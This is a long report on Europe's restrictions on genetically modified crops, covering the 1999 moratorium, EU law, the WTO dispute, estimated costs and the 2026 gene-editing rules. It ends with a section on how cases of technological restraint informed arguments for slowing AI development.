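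### What the first GM crops did

To make a GM crop, scientists insert a gene, usually from another species, into a plant cell and grow a whole plant from that cell. They call each successful insertion an event. Regulators approve events one at a time, and breeders can then cross an approved event into as many varieties as they like. Most GM crops that farmers adopted in the 1990s tolerated a weedkiller, resisted insects, or both.

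Glyphosate, a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Monsanto's researchers found a bacterium with a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, and put the gene for that version into soybeans. A farmer can spray a whole field of these soybeans after they have come up, killing the weeds but not the crop.

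Insect resistance came from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium whose proteins poison particular insects. When a caterpillar eats one of these proteins, the protein binds to the gut lining and opens holes in it, and the caterpillar stops feeding and dies. People and livestock lack the receptors the protein binds to. Monsanto's MON810 maize makes a Bt protein called Cry1Ab in its own tissues, according to Anses, the French food safety agency. The protein protects the plant against two species of corn borer, according to the *Relatório de acompanhamento de 2025* (2026) from DGAV, Portugal's food and veterinary authority. These caterpillars tunnel into the stalk, where sprays seldom reach them.

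### How Europeans lost trust

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

A month later the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating cattle with mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the episode led many Europeans to distrust officials and scientists who called a food safe.

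That spring the EU approved imports of Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybeans, and the first shipments arrived in the autumn. American exporters had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones. Soy goes into bread, margarine, chocolate and many other processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified beans, and most of these foods had no label like the one on the tomato purée. The new soybeans made weeding easier for American farmers but offered European shoppers no obvious benefit. Greenpeace protested against the shipments, and over the next few years activists in several countries tore up fields of GM crops.

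In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes, which carried a snowdrop gene for an insect-repelling protein, were experimental and not on sale, and Pusztai had not published the work. The institute supported him at first, then suspended him, seized his data and let his contract lapse. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, criticised the design of the experiment. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published some of the data in 1999 after five of its six reviewers approved. Pusztai's results were poor evidence of harm from any crop on the market, but to a public that remembered mad cow disease, the institute seemed to be silencing a scientist with bad news.

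Retailers acted before governments did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco announced similar policies in 1999, the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed, and the tomato purée disappeared from the shelves. No law required these changes, but once one chain could advertise itself as free of GM ingredients, its rivals had little reason to keep them.

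### A moratorium without a law

Under an EU directive of 1990, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one national government. If that government was in favour but another objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision for all the governments to vote on. Larger countries had more votes, and approval took 62 of the 87 votes in total, so governments with 26 votes between them could block it. If the governments failed to decide, the Commission had to decide for them. It did this in January 1997, when it approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments did not support. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks.

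The Commission issued its last approvals under this system in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would use their powers to block any new authorisation until the EU had laws on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*. Together they had 30 votes. Their statement, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), also cited "the need to restore public and market confidence". Six more governments, including Germany's, issued a softer statement asking for stricter rules.

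The French government evidently knew its position was legally weak. The Independent reported that France wanted a declaration to protect member states from legal challenge. The EU's environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, replied to the French proposal that a general suspension did not look practical and that the Commission had "a clear legal obligation" to process applications, according to BioWorld.

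Even so, the Commission did not overrule the governments for nearly five years. It mostly held back its draft decisions, and national authorities let applications wait. In 2000 the Commission proposed a way to end the deadlock, but environment ministers meeting in Paris ruled out an early end to the moratorium, BioWorld reported. David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumers, tried again to restart approvals after the governments agreed on new labelling rules. According to Just Food's *EU*, Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria blocked the attempt because the European Parliament had not yet passed those rules.

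Under the de facto moratorium, companies could legally apply for approval but could not get an answer. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009), a legal and economic analysis of the dispute that followed, describes the moratorium as a political decision to withhold approvals until governments could agree on a more rigorous system. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission authorised a sweet maize called Bt-11 for food but not for planting.

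### The laws of 2001, 2003 and 2015

A 2001 directive replaced the 1990 one and took full effect in October 2002. It requires a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after a crop goes on sale, and a new approval decision at least every ten years. Two regulations followed in 2003. One created a single approval procedure for GM food and animal feed, with scientific assessment by the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The other requires companies to trace GM products through the supply chain and label them.

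A product needs a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a GM crop, even if processing has removed all trace of the altered DNA. Smaller amounts need no label if their presence is accidental. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, which later allowed Europe to import GM feed in bulk with little public notice.

The new laws did not end the deadlock. Approving or rejecting a GM crop requires a qualified majority, which now means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstentions count toward neither majority, and Germany has often abstained because its coalition parties disagreed. Most votes on GM crops therefore produce no result, and the decision passes to the Commission.

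When governments fail to reach a qualified majority for or against importing a GM crop, the Commission normally approves it. ISAAA's *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops* describes four such decisions. On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament voted by 442 to 196 against renewing the authorisation of a GM soybean, its thirty-first objection of this kind since the 2024 election, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*. These objections are not binding, and the Commission has continued to approve GM crops for import.

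The Commission has usually left applications to plant GM crops undecided. In February 2014 nineteen of the EU's 28 governments opposed an insect-resistant maize called 1507 and only five supported it, but the nineteen did not have enough votes to reject it. The Commission could have approved the maize but never did. The only new GM crop it has authorised for planting since 1998 is a potato grown for industrial starch. Its developer, the German company BASF, gave up selling it in Europe in 2012, less than two years after the approval.

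The EU's failure to decide on applications keeps new GM crops out of European fields, but it has also let MON810 stay. *Mon810 maize and teosinte hybridisation still unmonitored*, by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, explains that the EU authorised the maize in 1998 for ten years. The company applied for renewal in 2007, and the old authorisation remains valid because the Commission has never answered.

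Some governments also banned crops that the EU had approved. The law allowed this only if new evidence suggested a danger to health or the environment. EFSA repeatedly found that the evidence did not justify the bans, but the Commission left them in place, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. The Commission did try to end bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg, but environment ministers rejected the attempt by a qualified majority in June 2005, Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005) reported.

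The EU then changed the law so that governments no longer had to claim a scientific reason for opting out of planting. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), a government can ask the company to exclude its territory while an application is pending, without giving any justification. After approval, it can ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, but not on the environmental risks that EFSA has already assessed.

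By the deadline of October 2015, nineteen member states had opted out for all or part of their territory, including the United Kingdom, which opted out for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not for England. Companies hardly resisted. In Germany, applicants did not object to the exclusion of the whole country, according to *National prohibitions*, a page by the federal food safety office (BVL). Monsanto had already announced in 2013 that it would withdraw its pending applications to plant new crops in the EU. The opt-outs did not change what farmers were planting at the time, because none of the five countries then growing GM maize was among the nineteen, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015).

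In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted easier rules for many gene-edited plants (European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026)). But crops such as MON810, which contain genes from unrelated species, remain under the older laws.

### What European farmers still grow

MON810 is now the only GM crop that Europeans may plant. The area planted with it peaked at almost 149,000 hectares in 2013 (Noisette 2024, *Surfaces d'OGM semées dans l'UE*). According to Anses, it fell to 48,225 hectares in 2023, when Spanish farmers were short of water for irrigation, and rose to 70,317 in 2024.

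Spain grows nearly all of the GM crops still planted in Europe. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives an estimate of almost 70,000 hectares for Spain in 2025. Spanish farmers can choose among 82 maize varieties, all containing MON810, a trait that protects the plant against the corn borer. They plant them mainly in the Ebro valley in the north-east, where the corn borer is a permanent pest, and have little reason to pay for the trait elsewhere. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and expects no new GM crop to reach the Spanish market within five years. Companies and universities run very few field trials in Spain because they doubt they could ever sell the results.

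Genetically modified maize has almost vanished from Portugal. DGAV counted 575 hectares in 2025, 37% less than the year before and 0.7% of the country's maize. A farmer who wants to plant it must take a training course, notify the authorities, inform the neighbours and keep the crop apart from ordinary maize, for example by distance or by planting border rows. Since 2005, 1,970 farmers have taken the course, but only 28 planted the maize in 2025. Inspectors questioned eight of these growers, and all eight said it had been worthwhile. Seven planned to sow it again. All eight had grown it before and chosen to return to it, so their answers reveal little about why other farmers gave up.

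Besides the approval rules, difficulty in selling the harvest and the threat that activists will destroy it discourage planting, according to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021). Both the department and the Genetic Literacy Project favour GM crops, but European activists have destroyed enough fields to make the fear of losing a crop reasonable.

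### The trade dispute

The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. They challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular products, and individual countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved. The case depended on a WTO agreement about food, animal and plant health. Under it, governments may choose how much protection they want, but they must base restrictions on a scientific assessment of risk and must not delay approvals unduly.

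The three judges on the WTO panel took three years to reach their ruling. The EU had denied that a moratorium existed, but the panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and that it had caused undue delay. According to the WTO's summary, reprinted in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), the panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute.

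The panel also ruled against every national ban before it. WTO rules allow a government to restrict a product provisionally while scientific evidence is insufficient. The panel decided this exception did not apply, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops and the governments had produced no risk assessment to support their bans.

The ruling against the EU was narrow. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a legal commentary, points out that the panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU's approval system is lawful. The complainants had challenged how that system operated but not the legislation behind it.

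The panel also avoided ruling on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it. The EU argued that the principle had become part of international law. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel called its legal status "unsettled" and said it did not need to resolve the matter. The panel also did not apply a UN treaty on trade in living GM organisms that includes the principle, because the complaining countries had not joined it.

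The remedy was weak too. Approvals had resumed in 2004, so the panel asked the EU to end the general moratorium only to the extent that it still existed. The EU did not appeal. The United States reserved its right to retaliate with trade sanctions, but in January 2008 it decided to hold off while it sought normal trade in GM products, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. Argentina's settlement promised regular talks on biotechnology, according to the European Commission's *EU and Argentina settle WTO case on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2010). The US trade representative's website still lists the American case as pending.

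The exporters won the case but did not get the approval system they wanted. On the day Canada settled, BIO (2009), the American biotechnology industry's lobby group, complained that 70 products were waiting for EU approval, up from 40 a year earlier. The ruling had even less effect on planting. France banned MON810 maize in 2008 and Germany banned it in 2009, years after the panel had rejected similar bans. European farmers planted more GM maize between the ruling and 2013, but the EU had approved that maize before the moratorium began.

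### Soy for European livestock

Much of the protein in European animal feed comes from imported soy, most of it from GM varieties that European farmers are not allowed to grow. Soy meal, the protein-rich material left after processors press the oil out of the beans, is hard to replace in animal feed, and Europe produces few soybeans. The European Commission's *Oilseeds and Protein Crops market situation* (2026) gives these figures for marketing years that run from summer to summer:

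| Million tonnes | 2025/26 | 2026/27 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans harvested in the EU | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Soybeans imported | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Soy meal imported | 20.2 | 20.5 |

The Commission does not report GM soy imports separately, but most of the EU's soy imports come from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where farmers plant GM varieties on well over 90% of their soy land. According to S&P Global, Brazil sent the EU 11.7 million tonnes of soy meal in 2025, half of its record exports. S&P Global attributes the demand mainly to low prices.

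By a rough calculation, growing the soy that the EU imports would take more than 150 times as much land as the EU plants with GM maize. A tonne of soybeans yields about 0.8 tonnes of meal, so the imports of 2025/26 correspond to some 40 million tonnes of beans. At the American average of about 3.6 tonnes per hectare, those beans would need roughly 11 million hectares. Some of the soy is not GM, however, and the oil from beans crushed abroad may go to other buyers.

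If the moratorium had cut off this supply of feed, European meat would have become more expensive and livestock farmers would have fought the moratorium. Governments kept the crops out of the countryside, where voters would have seen them, but allowed them in animal feed because the labelling rules kept that use out of sight. This probably made the restrictions on planting much easier to keep.

### Shoppers, retailers and governments

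Retailers and food manufacturers are the main reason that GM ingredients are rare in European shops. EU law permits many GM crops in food if they are labelled, so supermarkets could stock them now. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain have removed GM ingredients to avoid labelling them, although Spaniards worry more about pesticide residues than about GM ingredients. It is hard to know how many shoppers would refuse GM food, because they have rarely been offered it. The tomato purée sold well before the controversy, which suggests that a low price can overcome mild distrust, but opinion of GM food hardened afterwards.

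Government decisions did more than consumer refusal to keep European farmers from planting GM crops. A farmer can still sell GM maize for animal feed, as Spanish farmers do, and pork from pigs fed on it carries no GM label. The best evidence for the role of government comes from Romania, where farmers planted weedkiller-tolerant soybeans on more than 100,000 hectares in 2006. They had to stop when the country joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had not approved the crop for planting.

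Even under looser rules, some European farmers would not have planted GM crops. Portugal's experience shows that farmers may ignore a legal crop if it solves a problem few of them have and requires enough paperwork. But that evidence covers only one trait from the 1990s. Farmers in Brazil and the United States have almost completely adopted a much wider range of traits, and many European farmers would probably have done the same with soy and maize.

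The 1999 declaration is unusually direct evidence of deliberate restraint. Five governments announced that they would stop approvals until the EU had labelling rules. Many governments still resisted planting after the EU adopted those rules in 2003, so the lack of rules cannot have been their only objection. The 2015 opt-outs are even clearer evidence, because governments asked for the right to refuse crops that EFSA had judged safe, and most of them used it.

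Other parts look more like friction, or like politicians avoiding responsibility. The EU denied at the WTO that it had a moratorium, and the Commission has left applications unanswered for years when it could have rejected them. Retailers were trying to keep customers and did not have to decide whether the technology should exist. Ministers probably did not think they were giving up much, and estimates of the lost yields and farm income vary widely.

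Europe's restraint did not spread far. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, and China's GM area grew by 79% in one year. The rest of the world grows about 3,000 hectares of GM crops for every hectare of GM maize in the EU.

Europe had some influence abroad as a customer. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their harvest. Europe had no such effect on soy, because its livestock farmers needed it and its governments would not stop them buying it. A group of countries that tried to restrain foreign AI developers by refusing their products would have the same difficulty once its own businesses relied on those products.

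## What the crop restrictions cost, and the new rules for gene-edited plants

European farmers lost income because their governments kept them from growing most GM crops. Published estimates put the loss at less than €1 billion a year, a small fraction of one percent of the value of what European farms produce. Economists have found much larger losses in poor, warm countries, some of which banned the crops partly to protect their exports to Europe. The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited plants shows how far governments were willing to relax the restrictions.

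### How much more farmers grow and earn

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies that compared GM soybeans, maize and cotton with ordinary ones on farms or trial plots. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Profit here means revenue minus costs such as seed and pesticide, before the farmer pays for land and machinery.

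The results depended heavily on the trait:

| Average effect | Insect-resistant crops | Weedkiller-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide, including weedkiller | −42% | No clear change |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64%, but with too few studies to rule out a loss |

European farmers would probably gain less than these averages. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points lower in developed countries than in developing ones, and profit gains were 60 points lower. Farmers in poor, hot countries lose more of their harvest to insects, and they often pay less for GM seed because companies have not patented most GM crops there.

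Studies that declared industry funding did not report significantly larger yield gains than other studies, but studies in peer-reviewed journals reported gains 12 percentage points larger than those published elsewhere. Klümper and Qaim suspect that reports by campaign groups lowered the average outside journals. Journals may also be more likely to publish striking results, but many of the studies omitted the statistics needed to test for this properly.

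Farm studies are also a poor guide to what a whole country would gain, since the farmers who choose GM seed may be more skilled or have worse pests. In *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (2022), Hansen and Wingender instead used national harvests of 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. When a country approved GM maize, for example, they measured how much faster its maize yields grew than its yields of crops with no GM varieties, such as wheat. They then subtracted the same difference in countries that banned GM maize. Comparing maize with wheat removes the effects of national influences such as good weather or new subsidies, and comparing countries removes the effect of worldwide improvements in maize breeding.

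Ten years after approval, average yields of the approved crops were about 40% higher than they would otherwise have been, with cotton gaining most. In countries as rich and cool as the United States, however, only cotton yields rose. American farmers still plant GM maize and soybeans because these crops make weeds and insects cheaper to control. Most European farmers would probably also save money and time without harvesting much more.

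### From one hectare to the whole of Europe

The simplest way to estimate the yearly loss is to multiply the gain per hectare by the area where farmers could use the crop. European farmers who planted insect-resistant maize in 2007 earned an extra €186 per hectare on average, according to *EU Losing Out on Contributions to Sustainable Farming from Biotech Crops* (2009). The article, from ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, gives two possible areas of adoption, 2.25 million and 4 million hectares.

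| Insect-resistant maize in the EU | Smaller area | Larger area |
|---|---|---|
| Area planted | 2.25 million hectares | 4 million hectares |
| Yearly gain at €186 per hectare | About €420 million | About €740 million |
| ISAAA's estimate, which allows for pest pressure | €160 million | €247 million |
| Average gain per hectare in that estimate | €71 | €62 |
| Remaining gain, after the €21 million farmers already earned | About €140 million | About €225 million |

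Simple multiplication overstates the gain by a factor of two and a half to three, because the farmers who already plant the maize are mostly those with the worst corn borer infestations, and the seed is worth less to everyone else. European farm output was worth roughly €350 billion a year at the time, so even if restrictions explain all of the remaining gap, they cost farmers only 0.04% to 0.06% of output.

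Adding more crops raises the total. In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011) covered maize, soybeans, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet, but counted only land where farmers could expect to benefit. They estimated that European farmers were forgoing €443 million to €929 million a year, mainly because they paid more for inputs such as pesticides. That is 0.13% to 0.27% of output, or less than €2 a year for each person in the EU.

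*Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) puts the average gain to farmers worldwide at $106 per hectare. At that rate, Europeans would have earned roughly $1.1 billion more a year if they had planted GM crops on a tenth of their arable land, about 10 million hectares. This is similar to the earlier estimate.

These totals are small partly because the available GM crops are poorly suited to Europe. Wheat is the EU's largest crop, and for most of this period no company sold GM wheat anywhere. Europe grows little cotton, the crop that has benefited most from genetic modification. Farmers would also have to pay to keep GM harvests separate from ordinary ones, as Portugal already requires.

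Multiplying a gain per hectare by an area also assumes that prices stay the same. If all Europe's maize growers cut their costs or harvested more, the price of maize would tend to fall, and some of the benefit would pass from the growers to livestock farmers and shoppers.

Pests and weeds also adapt. When farmers spray glyphosate on the same fields every year, the few weeds that survive it multiply. American farmers now have to use additional weedkillers against resistant weeds, and some insects in the United States and India have evolved resistance to Bt proteins. Estimates based on the first years of a GM crop may therefore overstate its later value. But Hansen and Wingender found that countries that adopted GM crops in the 1990s still had the yield gains after twenty years.

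Park and colleagues expected the loss to grow as companies brought out new GM crops elsewhere. Nobody has a good estimate of the loss from crops that companies never developed because they expected Europe to reject them. Some research did leave Europe when BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States in 2012.

### Land and greenhouse gases

Higher yields can reduce emissions by letting farmers grow the same amount of food on less land. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that planting existing GM crops in Europe could cut emissions by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about as much as the EU's most polluting power plant emits (The Breakthrough Institute, *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*) and equals 7.5% of Europe's agricultural emissions (ISAAA, *Adoption of GM Crops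 Can Help Fight Climate Change*, 2022).

Most of the emissions saving would happen abroad. Europe would import less food and feed, including soy from Brazil, so farmers there would have less reason to clear forest (University of Bonn, 2022). At $51 a tonne, the value AI Impacts used for nuclear power, the saving would be worth about $1.7 billion a year. That is more than European farmers would gain, but almost none of it would go to them or to seed companies.

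The estimate depends on European yields rising. If Hansen and Wingender are right that GM maize, soybeans and oilseed rape do little for yields in rich, cool countries, most of the saving disappears. Farmers abroad might also keep clearing land to supply other buyers. Kenis and Van Dyck, in *Genetically modified crops aren't a solution to climate change*, reject the climate argument altogether and associate it with the biotech industry.

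### Losses outside Europe and the delay of Golden Rice

Hansen and Wingender estimated that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's harvest in 2019, and would have added another $69 billion if no country had banned farmers from growing them. The second figure is less reliable. They valued the extra crops at existing prices, although harvesting 28% more maize would probably have lowered its price, and they used results from the countries that approved GM crops to predict results in the rest. Their finding that poor countries lose most from the bans is plausible, because Sub-Saharan Africa has warm weather, grows a lot of maize and cotton, and depends heavily on farming.

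European policy is partly responsible for those bans. Many African governments feared losing agricultural exports to Europe, according to research that Hansen and Wingender cite. Mexico allowed farmers to plant GM soybeans in 2012, then withdrew permission when honey producers feared losing sales in Europe. The trade economist Kym Anderson concluded that such caution was a mistake for Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Anderson argues that strict rules in the EU and elsewhere greatly reduced the benefits of GM crops for developing countries, in the abstract reproduced in Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans* (2010).

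The timing of approvals mattered too. Colombia and Bolivia let companies run field trials and safety assessments at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required companies to do one after the other. This procedural delay gave opponents time to organise, and by the time companies were ready to sell, the opposition was strong enough to secure a deliberate halt.

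Critics of the opposition to GM crops most often cite Golden Rice. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced in 2000 that they had added genes to rice that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

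In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They also calculated that, to justify the delay, the Indian government would have had to value the crop's drawbacks at $199 million a year or more.

The estimate of lives lost assumes that Golden Rice was available from the early 2000s, but the first version contained little beta-carotene. In 2005 researchers produced a version with up to 23 times as much, but breeders then struggled to match the yields of local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that the rice was still not ready, and found little support for the claim that activists caused the delay. Governments can also give children vitamin A capsules or add the vitamin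 to other foods, so the benefit of the rice depends on how many children those programmes miss.

Opponents have had a clearer effect since then. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace and local farmers' groups sued. European rules did not apply in India or the Philippines, so not all of the 1.4 million years of life lost should be attributed to Europe's own restrictions.

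### How gene editing differs from inserting foreign genes

Monsanto's scientists gave maize and soybeans genes from bacteria, which no breeder could have done by crossing plants. Gene editing usually changes the DNA a plant already has. In the most common method, CRISPR, scientists make a short strand of RNA that matches the stretch of DNA they want to change. The RNA guides an enzyme there, which cuts the DNA. The cell repairs the cut but often loses or adds a few letters of genetic code, which can switch a gene off. Scientists can also supply a template so that the cell makes a specific change.

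*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, compared it to a surgical scalpel. Breeders have used a much cruder method since the mid-twentieth century. They expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and then breed from the few plants that turn out better. EU law exempts these plants from its GM rules because people have grown and eaten them safely for decades.

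In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption does not cover methods that appeared or mostly developed after the EU adopted its GM directive in 2001. A plant with one precise edit therefore needed full GM approval, while a plant with many random mutations needed none. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, though the court was only interpreting an old law.

The ruling was also difficult to enforce. If an edit produces a DNA sequence that could have arisen naturally, no laboratory test can show whether it came from editing. An importer could sell edited grain as ordinary grain, and inspectors would have to rely on records from abroad.

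### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Commission proposed separate rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 4 December 2025, after a long and difficult process (Wolff, *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*). The member states formally adopted their position in April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). The remaining eighteen countries contain about two-thirds of the EU's population, barely more than the required 65%, so one more abstention by a country the size of Sweden would have blocked the law.

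The EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. To qualify, a plant may have any amount of DNA deleted, but no more than 20 letters of genetic code replaced or inserted at a time. Longer insertions are allowed only if the sequences come from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. The regulation also allows no more than 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so plants with several copies, such as wheat, can have more changes in total.

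Once officials have confirmed that a plant meets these limits, farmers can grow it almost like any other crop. Breeders must label the seeds, but food companies do not have to label the food. National governments cannot use the 2015 opt-out to ban these plants. Organic farmers are not allowed to use them.

Category 2 covers edited plants with more extensive changes. They still need authorisation and labels, though the risk assessment is more flexible than before. The final law still lets governments ban Category 2 plants on their territory, which the Commission's 2023 proposal would have prevented.

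Category 1 also excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticidal substance, even if they contain no foreign DNA. These are the same two traits that made GM crops profitable in the 1990s. The 2023 proposal had no such exclusion. The regulation's preamble cites the danger of resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to useful insects such as pollinators.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures for checking these plants and was collecting evidence for that work in September 2026.

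Two lawsuits could still overturn the law. Slovakia sued at the EU's Court of Justice, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others sued at the General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Týden's *Fico* (2026) reports that Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said the government was worried about the effects on health and that the change was only about business. Neither court had ruled by early December 2026.

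England loosened its rules sooner than the EU, and by more. Its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 removed edited organisms from the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same genetic changes. The detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025, more than two years before the EU's will take effect. England sets no numerical limit on edits, does not exclude weedkiller-tolerant plants, and does not require food companies to label the products. The act also covers animals, which the EU left out, but ministers have not yet put that part into practice. England still requires full GM approval for crops with foreign genes, and Scotland and Wales have kept the stricter rules for edited crops as well.

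### Whether Europe has ended its restraint

The EU has narrowed its restrictions without ending them. The 2026 law states that there is "no indication" that the existing requirements for crops with genes from unrelated species need to change. In February 2026 the EU's highest court also upheld Italy's ban on planting MON810 maize, in a case involving a farmer who had grown it anyway (Court of Justice of the EU, press release, 2026). GMWatch's *Review 606*, by a group that campaigns against GM crops, acknowledges that the industry won on gene editing but notes that it has not managed to roll back the older restrictions.

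Those restrictions have lasted for more than a quarter of a century, through food price spikes and the adoption of GM crops across the Americas. Hansen and Wingender found that few countries have changed their policy after settling on one. This is good evidence that governments can keep refusing a technology long after rivals have adopted it, though it would be stronger if Europe had given up more. EU farmers together lose less income each year than Germany alone lost by closing reactors, which Jarvis and colleagues estimated at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Europe also kept most of the benefit to consumers by importing GM feed.

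Gene editing put the restrictions under more pressure, and the EU agreed to exempt many edited plants within eight years of the court ruling that had brought them under the GM rules. These plants promised things that Europeans wanted for themselves, such as resistance to drought and disease, and legislators hoped they would reduce farmers' dependence on imports. Legislators could also reasonably argue that the plants were safer than the ones Europe had originally rejected, so they were not simply giving in to commercial pressure. But they were also responding to a new method that inspectors could not reliably detect. An AI halt would be similarly vulnerable if developers found ways to train powerful models that existing monitoring could not detect.

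## How the historical cases entered the AI debate

Before 2022, people who worried about advanced AI mostly discussed how to make it safe. Few seriously considered stopping it, because they assumed commercial and military rivalry would defeat any attempt. Between 2022 and 2024, several researchers tested that assumption against the history of other technologies.

### Technologies that nobody built

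The legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed many delayed and abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union dropped OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

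Maas argued that people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that were planned and never built. They may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if officials dropped it because of the danger or a treaty.

Memory is probably biased in this way, but a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people feared and built anyway. Many of the listed projects also offered too little to justify their expense or danger. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were costly and dangerous, and ordinary aircraft already existed. Maas accepted that officials dropped some projects because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

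Maas also warned that AI lacks several features that made earlier projects easier to stop. A nuclear-powered aircraft takes many years to develop, earns nothing until it flies and depends on one government's budget, so a few officials can end it. AI companies sell each model while they develop the next, and no single institution controls the field. Public aversion, which helped stop some earlier technologies, also seemed weaker for AI. Maas concluded that history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic, and recommended studying restraint as a backup strategy.

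Four months later Grace made a bolder case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace complained that AI safety researchers were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious, and that they tended to treat any economic pressure as unlimited. Grace argued that people restrain technologies all the time, and that the pressures against doing so are finite and often weak.

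Grace added that a machine likely to destroy its owner has no economic value, so there is no deep economic incentive to build it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, people would build it only by mistake. But that mistake is easy to make, because developers respond to the profit they expect, and a developer who thinks the danger is small has the full incentive to build it.

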